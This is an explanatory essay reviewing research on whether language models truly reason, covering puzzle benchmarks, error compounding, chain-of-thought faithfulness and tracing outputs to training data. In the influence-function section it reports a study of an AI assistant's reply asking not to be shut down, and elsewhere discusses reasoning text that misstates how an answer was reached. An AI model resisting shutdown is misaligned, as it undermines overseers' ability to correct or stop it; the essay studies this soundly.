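Most of this debate began with an experiment at Apple, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used puzzles because their results from mathematics tests were ambiguous. The models they tested did worse on the 2025 edition of an American school competition than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on the 2025 one. The models may have read the 2024 questions during training.

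The most important of their puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs, and n disks of different sizes sit on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a disk on a smaller one, and has to get the whole stack to the third peg. The standard method is to move the n - 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

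M(n) = 2 M(n - 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2^n - 1.

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, although the method stays the same.

In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty square. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. Shojaee and colleagues gave these puzzles to the reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also tested DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode switched off. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move.

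On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. These models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but started to write less near the size at which they failed, even though they had most of their token allowance left. This drop in output was largest in o3-mini.

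Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method for two of the puzzles into the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same sizes. The number of moves a model could get right also varied with the puzzle and its size. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the 50th with twelve. It nearly always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, yet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. This is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect because a solver who knows the Hanoi method never has to search, while River Crossing has no equally simple method when the boat is small.

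### Output limits, impossible puzzles and tools

Alex Lawsen replied that the models had stopped writing because the answers were too long, not because they could not work them out. According to *Misinterpreting Model Failures*, a set of notes on his reply, models often broke off a long Hanoi solution with a remark such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A program that checks only the list of moves counts the unfinished solution as a failure to reason.

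The arithmetic supports him for the largest puzzles. If each move takes about ten tokens, the list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for twelve disks and 82,000 for thirteen, which is more than the allowance. The prompt also told the models to write out the complete list whenever they explored a solution, so even twelve disks would not fit if a model wrote the list once in its reasoning and again in its answer. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than twelve disks. But a shortage of space does not explain the errors with eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,600 tokens and the first wrong move typically came around the 40th.

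Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse and had trouble even with four disks, often making legal moves that shuffled disks back and forth. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that output length is not the whole cause. However, splitting the task leaves the total number of moves unchanged, and a single wrong move can still ruin the attempt, so the failures could come from not understanding the puzzle or from a build-up of small errors.

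The objection to River Crossing was more damaging. A boat for three people can take at most five pairs across, but Apple's original experiment included larger groups, so the models failed at puzzles that have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and say that their finding stands, because the models mostly failed with three or more pairs.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, so the early failure was a limit of the models Apple tested. Gemini struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, but it solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. That version leaves almost nothing to work out, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, without any actor leaving their agent. This takes 98 round trips and a final crossing, or 197 crossings in all.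 The result does show that a 2025 model could repeat a simple routine about 200 times without a mistake.

Critics also asked why the models could not use tools. Lawsen reported that the same models could write a short program that prints the whole Hanoi solution, which suggests that they knew the method. Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to measure reasoning, and that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. A model could indeed write such a famous program from memory, but a model that fails to list 1,023 moves may equally well know the method and make a mistake along the way.

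### How small errors add up

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that the failures on long puzzles are mostly slips of this kind. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it gets all t steps right with probability p^t. The table applies this formula to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
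|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 0% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time thus solves the ten-disk puzzle on only about 36% of attempts. The table also shows why the success rate can seem to collapse suddenly even when the error rate per move stays the same. Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. A success rate of 90% falls to 81% with one more disk, then to 66%, 43%, 18% and 3% as further disks are added one at a time.

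By the same formula, a model can complete ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps half the time, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that would hardly show up on a test of single questions lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

To test execution separately from planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between -99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. The task needs no plan and no outside knowledge. When it had to answer directly, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake.

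The error rate also rose as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues suspected that earlier mistakes made further ones more likely, since a model trained to continue text may follow a run of wrong answers with another. They edited earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors, and accuracy at turn 100 fell as the errors increased. The effect remained in very large models but disappeared in Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on. This effect therefore probably does not explain Apple's results, which came largely from reasoning models.

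Apple's results do not fit a constant error rate either. If every move carried the same risk of error, the first mistake would come after about as many moves with twelve disks as with ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made it much earlier with twelve, so something about the larger puzzle made each move less reliable.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a possible reason. At each step, a language model uses its attention heads to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter. They propose that attention is always slightly inaccurate, that the inaccuracies add up over a long text of similar tokens, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go, q. When q is 2, it reduces to

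accuracy = 1 - exp(-1 / (r c^2)).

When r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Accuracy stays nearly perfect at first and then drops quickly, although the method stays the same. Raju and Netrapalli compared the formula with results from about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks. The formula fitted well in many cases, deviated in some, and failed completely in one. The match is only moderate evidence for the mechanism, because they adjusted r and q for each model and prompt, and many formulas can be made to fit a falling curve. It is still enough to show that a collapse in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a collapse in reasoning.

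*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a study partly from Apple itself, provides more direct evidence. The researchers gave o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and two other models the best strategy for two of the puzzles and asked for one move at a time, showing only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini got any given move wrong at most 8% of the time. If the mistakes are random, a majority vote over several tries removes most of them.

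In Checker Jumping, by contrast, nearly all the errors fell on a few positions, where o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. It usually picked a legal and sensible move, but when it wrote down the new position it omitted one checker from a long row of red ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Voting doesn't help when most of the votes contain the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé got further by having the models predict several moves ahead and combining predictions made from neighbouring positions, which took o4-mini from 11 checkers a side to 13.

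We would not say that a person who lost count of a row of identical checkers had failed to understand the game. These errors support the view of Sinha and colleagues that the models had the procedure but could not carry it out reliably. They also contradict the assumption behind p^t that every step is equally likely to go wrong. But if "reasoning" means the ability to apply an algorithm reliably to cases of any length, it is fair to say that the models of 2025 lacked it.

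### Whether newer models still fail

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck blames such failures on a training quirk that, he told Quanta Magazine in July 2026, is absent from GPT-5.5 and later models. He called Apple's results "wrong" and thought the experiments worth repeating. He gave no figures, and there appears to be no published rerun of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model, so his claim is neither confirmed nor refuted.

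The nearest published tests used slightly older models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, among them Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They report that accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%. The paper is not a strong source, since it lists sizes for commercial models that their makers have not published. Its main inference is also doubtful. Utsho and colleagues assume that real reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt decline points to pattern matching. Yet the formula they give for compounding errors in the Tower of Hanoi implies an abrupt decline for any solver that makes occasional slips.

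Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers each reasoning model could look up and add in one reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. They found large differences between models from the same year.

| Model | Steps in one reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

By the p^t formula, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 steps. If it were equally accurate at the Tower of Hanoi, it would solve the ten-disk puzzle about 90% of the time. This estimate is rough, because numbers can be added in any order, while each Hanoi move depends on the one before. Still, the range from 120 to 2,176 shows that the length at which language models fail is not fixed.

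### A long problem with a one-word answer

Tal Linzen's group at New York University gave models an invented grammar and a string of symbols and asked whether the grammar can produce the string (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *RELIC*). The objection about output length does not apply to this test, because the answer is yes or no however hard the problem is.

In a small example of the task, the rules turn S into A B, A into C D, and B into E F, and then turn C, D, E and F into the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72. Starting from S, this grammar can produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". Petty and colleagues generated 200 random grammars, some with several hundred rules, and strings of up to 50 symbols. There are so many possible combinations that the models had almost certainly never seen these problems.

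The models did well on small grammars and short strings. Across the whole test, where guessing scores 50%, o3 reached 70.4%, GPT-4.1 mini 63.4% and o4-mini 59.2%. As the grammars approached 500 rules, every model fell to chance or below.

In theory, the number of written steps a model of this type needs for the task grows at least in proportion to the size of the grammar and to the length of the string raised to the power 1.7. Doubling the string's length therefore requires at least 3.2 times as many steps. The models' output instead peaked early, at around a tenth of the token limit, and then shrank as the strings got longer.

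Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the responses of the GPT-4.1 models, whose written reasoning is visible, by method. On short strings, the models often tried to build the string from the rules. On longer ones, they increasingly argued from superficial features, such as the string's length. One model correctly rejected a string, but only because it lacked a symbol that was not in the grammar. The models switched to guessing at about the string length where their output began to shrink, a pattern Petty and colleagues call "quiet quitting". OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their output shrank in the same way, so Petty and colleagues infer that these models were also guessing.

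This is better evidence of missing reasoning than the Tower of Hanoi results, because the models abandoned the procedure rather than making slips while following it. It also shows that the same model can apply a valid method to a short problem and rely on rough heuristics for a longer one of the same kind. The paper came out in July 2026, but Petty and colleagues ran OpenAI's models in April and May 2025, so the scores come from models several generations old.

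### Visual analogies and games without instructions

A model can also get the right answer by a rule that nobody intended. Quanta Magazine describes a study by Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, who gave reasoning models visual puzzles similar to analogies. The models scored very well, but some of their success came from "surface-level 'shortcuts'". For instance, if the intended rule is to keep the largest shape and delete the rest, the largest shape in every example might also have the highest colour number. A solver could then get full marks by keeping the shape with the highest number, without noticing size. Accuracy alone therefore overstates how well a model has grasped the intended idea. The model still worked out the shortcut from the examples, though, so using it is not evidence of memorization.

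ARC-AGI-3 makes such accidents less likely to last. It is a set of 135 small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI systems adapt to new tasks. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. Later levels build on earlier ones, so a wrong theory that happens to work on the first level tends to fail on the second.

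In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what went wrong in 160 recorded games. The models often noticed what a control did without working out how it served the goal. They also mistook the new games for famous ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves testing those games' rules. The recombination view predicts this kind of error, in which a model fits a new game to a familiar template. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then applied the same idea to the second level and never recovered.

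Those scores went out of date within months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the following:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100% |

Part of the jump comes from a change in the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of connecting the model to the games. In the Standard setup, which also produced the spring scores, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself, and GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7%. In the other setup, OpenAI's own software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, and the model scored 99.9%. In the Standard setup alone, the best OpenAI score still rose from 0.43%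 to 62.7% in less than a year.

GPT-6 Astra also played differently, writing compact notes in a code of its own. The notes recorded where objects were, which screen position operated which control, and the order in which to change the lengths of several moving parts. With OpenAI's software, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. A system that had to try everything would need more actions than people do.

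This is strong evidence against the idea that models can only match a new problem to one they have read about. ARC Prize bases its scores on games that are not public, so a model could not have memorized their solutions. Developers may well have trained their models on similar games, since ARC Prize publishes some examples, but this practice would help a person too. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

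### Whether the written steps produce the answer

With the reasoning setting at "none", GPT-6 Astra's two scores still differed widely, at 96.7% with OpenAI's software and 35.2% in the Standard setup. Much of the software's benefit may therefore have come from a better record of the game rather than from the model's chain of thought. To find out what the written steps contribute, researchers have to change them and see what happens to the answer.

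Several experiments of this kind, reviewed in Quanta Magazine, suggest that the wording matters little. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group replaced the correct reasoning in a model's training examples with incorrect or irrelevant reasoning, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. When they trained a model only on correct reasoning, it still sometimes wrote invalid steps before giving the right solution. The model had evidently learned to reach answers without relying on valid steps. Kambhampati compares the text to mumbling that jogs the memory, which fits his view that models work by approximate retrieval.

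A 2024 study from New York University went further and replaced the intermediate text with rows of dots. On some tasks the dots worked as well as readable steps. The network does another round of calculation at every token, including each dot, and later positions can use the results through attention. The dots therefore let the model do more calculation, even though they contain no information about the problem and a reader cannot see the calculation.

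Dots should help with calculations that can run side by side, but much less with a long chain where each step depends on the one before. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence at each position. If it writes "the total is now 47", it can start from 47 at the next position. A dot is the same whatever the network has calculated, so it can't pass on an intermediate result this way.

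In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote for mathematics questions had very little effect on the answer. Removing half of the steps barely lowered accuracy. This is good evidence that readers shouldn't treat the whole text as a record of how the model reached its answer, but weaker evidence that the text is useless. Much of a mathematician's scratch work consists of checks, restatements and abandoned attempts, and removing those wouldn't change the result either. The steps that did affect the answer may have contained the calculation.

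Written reasoning has a large effect on other tasks. When Sinha and colleagues asked for answers without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could not reliably add more than six numbers from the list. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. The theory that Petty and colleagues rely on also implies that a model of this design cannot solve their grammar problems in general unless it writes more steps as the problems grow. The network may answer short or familiar questions largely without the text, but it fails on long chains of dependent steps unless the text stores intermediate results.

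The text could play this role without being an honest explanation. Whether a model reasons depends on the calculation that produced its answer, not on how faithfully the text describes that calculation. A computer program with misleading comments still sorts a list correctly, because the comments play no part in the sorting, and people often solve a problem and then give a mistaken account of how they did it. Kambhampati's results show that a model can write invalid steps and still be right, which critics sometimes take as a sign that the model did not reason. An unfaithful chain of thought removes one piece of evidence that the model reasoned, but it doesn't show that the model did something else.

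The same gap makes a convincing chain of thought weak evidence on its own. A model may have been trained on thousands of worked solutions, so it could write plausible steps around an answer it reached by a shortcut. Petty and colleagues think this risk is low in their test, because unfaithful reasoning mostly appears when something in the prompt or training pushes the model towards a particular answer. For further evidence, they could compare the amount the models wrote with the amount of work the problem requires.

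## Tracing answers back to the training text

If a chain of thought does not reliably show where an answer came from, the training text may be a better place to look. Researchers count how often the terms of a problem occur in the corpus, search it for strings that match the model's output, or estimate how much each document contributed to an answer. These methods require access to the corpus, which the makers of the strongest models keep private. Most of the evidence therefore comes from weaker open models, such as GPT-J, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers published their training text.

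### Counting the terms of a problem

Someone who knows how to multiply should do about equally well at 23 × 18 and 24 × 18, however often each number appears in print. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether this holds for GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights. They counted how often each whole number appears in the Pile, the 800-gigabyte text collection GPT-J learned from. They then gave the model addition and multiplication problems and calculated its accuracy for each number that came first in a problem. Their measure was the average accuracy for the most frequent 10% of these numbers minus the average for the least frequent 10%.

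With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplication problems right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for numbers that were frequent in its training text than for infrequent ones. On addition problems it got 88.2% right, with a gap of 16.8 points. GPT-J's accuracy was over 20 points higher when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23. Even the infrequent numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, the text GPT-J was trained on. The gap vanished in only one task, converting decades to years, once the prompt had eight examples. That task only requires putting a zero on the end of the number, so the model could apply the same simple rule to frequent and infrequent numbers.

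Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency caused the gap, which could have other explanations. For example, common numbers are often round, and round numbers are easier to multiply. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* by changing the frequencies directly. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but France appears three times as often in the corpus of the OLMo-2 models. But writers generally mention large countries more often, so choosing the more familiar name is a useful shortcut.

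Chan and colleagues trained small models on ordinary text mixed with example comparisons of countries' sizes. The models at first chose the more frequent name, then favoured whichever name came first or last in the question, and finally chose the larger country. When the researchers evened out how often each country appeared, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison sooner, so frequency was a cause of the early errors. Models never learned the comparison when the examples made up 0.01% of the text, but with 1% they went straight from choosing the more frequent name to choosing the larger country.

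OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion weights, trained only on natural text, went through the phases in the same order, though a phase was missing for some tasks and model sizes. In the small models, a slight advantage for frequent names remained even late in training. A model may therefore be able to make the comparison even when its accuracy is linked to frequency, because an earlier habit can persist alongside the correct method.

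### Searching the corpus for matching text

To check whether a model copied a passage, a program has to search trillions of tokens quickly. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, do this with a suffix array, which works like the index of a book. A suffix is all the text from some position to the end, and the array lists every suffix in alphabetical order. For "the cat sat on the mat", the order is:

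1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

Both suffixes that start with "the" are next to each other, so the program can count the word by finding where this group begins and ends. It looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the word, and repeats. For a trillion tokens this takes about 40 steps.

The index can also serve as a language model without a neural network, which Liu and colleagues call the ∞-gram model. It finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs somewhere in the corpus, and counts what came next there:

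P(next token) = count(ending followed by that token) / count(ending).

In a test on human-written documents, with overlapping documents removed from the corpus, the ∞-gram model gave the actual next token a probability above one half for 47% of the tokens. Looking up old text is therefore enough to predict nearly half the tokens in new text, so fluent writing is weak evidence of reasoning. The model was good at completing common phrases and long words but poor at recalling facts.

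In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) used the same index to trace the answers of OLMo models through all their training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens including post-training. Their program finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data and keeps the most distinctive ones. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping results, and ranks the documents by the words they share with the conversation. Tracing a typical answer takes under five seconds.

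In one case, OLMo correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The program found one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the post-training data. This match doesn't show that the model copied the step, since anyone who calculates this number will write much the same line. The developers warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output.

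Exact matching can also miss copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test in which researchers renamed the variables in pieces of code. Each new name broke the match, so OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for pieces longer than 15 tokens. A model that copies a program and changes the names is filling in a template, but its output would look original under this method.

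String searches can measure how often models repeat long passages. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked the output of OLMo 3 32B and two 7-billion-weight models against their full training corpora. When they gave the models ordinary sentences to continue, the longest match averaged 13 to 18 tokens. At most 3 in 10,000 continuations were complete copies of 50 tokens or more, compared with 14 to 52 in 10,000 when the prompt was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, the models often reproduced licences, code and templates that occur many times in the corpus. All three were base models, but the result makes verbatim recall an unlikely explanation for most of what such models write, though it doesn't settle whether they recombine shorter pieces.

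*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the method to moral judgements by OLMo-2 32B and also found little overlap. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% were in its decision. This difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because a decision is much shorter than the reasoning before it and so has fewer tokens that could match.

### Correlating a model's probabilities with the corpus

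A model may rely on its training text without repeating any long passage. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, introduced a measure for this called distributional memorization. They took a phrase from a question and a related phrase from its answer, and calculated

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents containing both / occurrences of the question phrase.

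Suppose "Dracula" occurs 1,000 times in the corpus and 400 documents contain both "Dracula" and "Bram Stoker". The probability of the answer "Bram Stoker", based on the corpus, is then 400/1,000, or 0.4. The researchers repeated this calculation for many phrase pairs and compared the results with the language model's probabilities for the same answers.

The comparison uses a Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank. If the corpus gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 and the model gives them 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the correlation is 1, because the order is the same. A correlation near 0 means an answer's frequency in the corpus does not help predict the model's probability for it.

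For Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, the correlation was above 0.35 on trivia questions and tended to grow with model size. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it was weaker and shrank as models got larger. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation in translation or on the school word problems in GSM8K. They conclude that models depend on memorization for factual recall and on generalization for reasoning.

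The result for recall is convincing, but the result for mathematics is not, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems. The measure counts any departure from corpus frequencies as generalization, including errors by a model that cannot do the task. Finding no correlation on problems that a model cannot solve therefore tells us little about how a better model solves them.

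Newer studies complicate the contrast between recall and reasoning. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed Pythia models through training and compared them with the ∞-gram model on trivia questions. The Pythia models' correlation with the ∞-gram model rose, peaked, and then levelled off or fell slightly, while their accuracy kept improving. The ∞-gram model mostly used matches of five tokens or fewer, so the later gains in factual recall must have come from something other than closer imitation of short phrases.

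*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) appears to contradict Wang and colleagues' result for reasoning. It gives each token in a chain of thought a memorization score, and the scores were higher for applied mathematics and formula calculations than for simpler tasks such as counting and capitalization. The two findings can both be true, because a model could write many of its steps in familiar words, or recall a standard formula, even if the frequency of the final answer in the corpus didn't affect whether it gave that answer.

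In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) made a stricter comparison by counting exactly which tokens follow selected passages in the Pile and comparing these frequencies with the Pythia models' predictions. The match was almost perfect for about 20% of the passages, and it generally improved with larger models and more training. For many others the difference was large, including some common passages with many possible continuations. Izzo chose the passages to cover different lengths and frequencies, so the 20% figure does not apply to ordinary text. The mismatches do show that these models don't simply reproduce next-token frequencies from their training text, even for passages that occur in it.

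### Estimating the influence of a document

Correlations cannot show which documents made a model give an answer. The direct test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation. Influence functions use the trained model to estimate what would change, without retraining it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) derives the estimate as follows.

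Training looks for the weights, θ, that make the average error over the corpus as small as possible. Suppose a document z now counts for slightly more, so that training minimises

average error + ε L(z, θ),

where L(z, θ) is the model's error on z and ε is a small number. The best weights then shift by approximately

-ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The gradient, ∇L, gives the direction in which the error on z rises fastest, and the minus sign moves the weights the other way. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average error on the whole corpus curves around the current weights. Multiplying by its inverse keeps the shift small in directions where a change would greatly worsen the model's other predictions.

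Finally, let f be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. The influence of z on that answer is

I(z) = -∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The influence is the document's effect on the weights multiplied by the weights' effect on the answer. For a model with a single weight, suppose the gradient of f is 3, the Hessian is 2 and the gradient of the document's error is -4. The influence is then -3 × 1/2 × -4 = 6. If ε is 0.001, f rises by about 0.006, which makes the answer about 0.6% more probable. A document with negative influence makes the answer less probable.

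The Hessian for a model with seven billion weights would have about 49 billion billion entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent. They also left out the attention heads and searched only part of the corpus. These simplifications let them study models with up to 52 billion weights.

In one test, researchers looked for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings with the reply, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its subject. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Another was about a man trying to survive in a desert. Larger models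 generally drew on passages with a similar theme rather than similar wording. The influence was also spread over many passages, which is evidence against copying from a few.

Grosse and colleagues also found that when a prompt describes a person and the answer gives the name, a training passage that gives the name before the description has almost no influence. A reader who had understood the passage could work out either one from the other, so the models' generalization was less abstract than the first result suggests.

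### Which documents influence mathematical reasoning

The most detailed study to use this method on reasoning is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024). They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. Both models got the same questions about the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 - 4) * 7, and the larger one also solved linear equations. The researchers chose types of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time.

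They then scored 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each answer, including its written steps. For every question, they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. For the reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as present if its steps appeared in separate documents, for example 7 - 4 = 3 in one and 3 * 7 = 21 in another.

| | 7B model | 35B model |
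|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning answers found in the top 500 documents | 2 | 0 |
| Slope questions with the method in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The factual figure is probably lower for the larger model because its questions were more obscure, such as what year a particular library opened. The reasoning answers were not simply missing from the sample, since a partial search found documents containing answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. These documents were not among the 500 most influential.

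For the slope questions, the influential documents often showed how to do the calculation, either as computer code or as the formula

slope = (y₂ - y₁) / (x₂ - x₁).

A document that strongly influenced the answer to one reasoning question usually had a strong influence on others of the same type, such as slope questions with different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation, as expected if each fact comes from its own documents. To check whether the correlation arose only because the questions looked alike, Ruis and colleagues wrote similar-looking questions that required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. They did find that some of the original correlation came from the way the steps were laid out.

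Individual documents also influenced reasoning answers less than factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Many of the influential documents for reasoning contained code and mathematics, while many of those for facts came from Wikipedia and trivia. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from worked examples and descriptions, and did not retrieve the answers.

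The slope questions support this conclusion best. There are so many possible pairs of points that a model could rarely have read the answer, and documents containing the method ranked near the top for nearly every question. The arithmetic questions provide less clear evidence, because 3 * 7 = 21 must occur in a vast number of documents. Once a model has learned such a fact thoroughly, one more copy hardly changes the weights, so each copy would have little influence even if the model answered from memory. Comparing these questions with the factual ones doesn't solve the problem, because few of the facts in the factual questions are as common.

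Another doubt is that Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the corpus, because ranking all of it for even one question would take about as much computation as pretraining. The models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. The researchers think this is unlikely, because the documents they did find were clearly relevant and had consistent effects across questions. They accept that models may still retrieve answers that appeared often enough in training, and they do not claim that their results rule out contamination or the brittleness models show on altered problems.

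### How far to trust influence estimates

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, but developers usually stop before that point. It therefore estimates the effect of a small change near the finished weights, which can differ from the effect of retraining. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss larger reorganisations of the network during training. This is a serious gap for the study of reasoning, because a general procedure might form through such a reorganisation, and the formula might assign little influence to the documents that caused it.

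Two studies from late 2026 tested the method by retraining small models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked at 15 points of English grammar, such as the choice between "themselves" and "herself". For each one, they found the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the construction. Removing these before retraining lowered accuracy by a median of 12 percentage points more than removing similar sentences at random. It also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences with similar vocabulary. The influence scores had therefore identified text that affected accuracy, and the models had learned grammatical rules partly from sentences with a related structure.

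Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, got a more mixed result. They trained models with and without the sentences that show a grammatical pattern or mention a particular fact, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. The top-ranked text was relevant on average, but it did not always contain the pattern or fact. They also point out that in earlier studies, a plain search for shared words was better than influence methods at finding documents that state a fact. Failing to find an answer among the influential documents is therefore weaker evidence than finding a method there.

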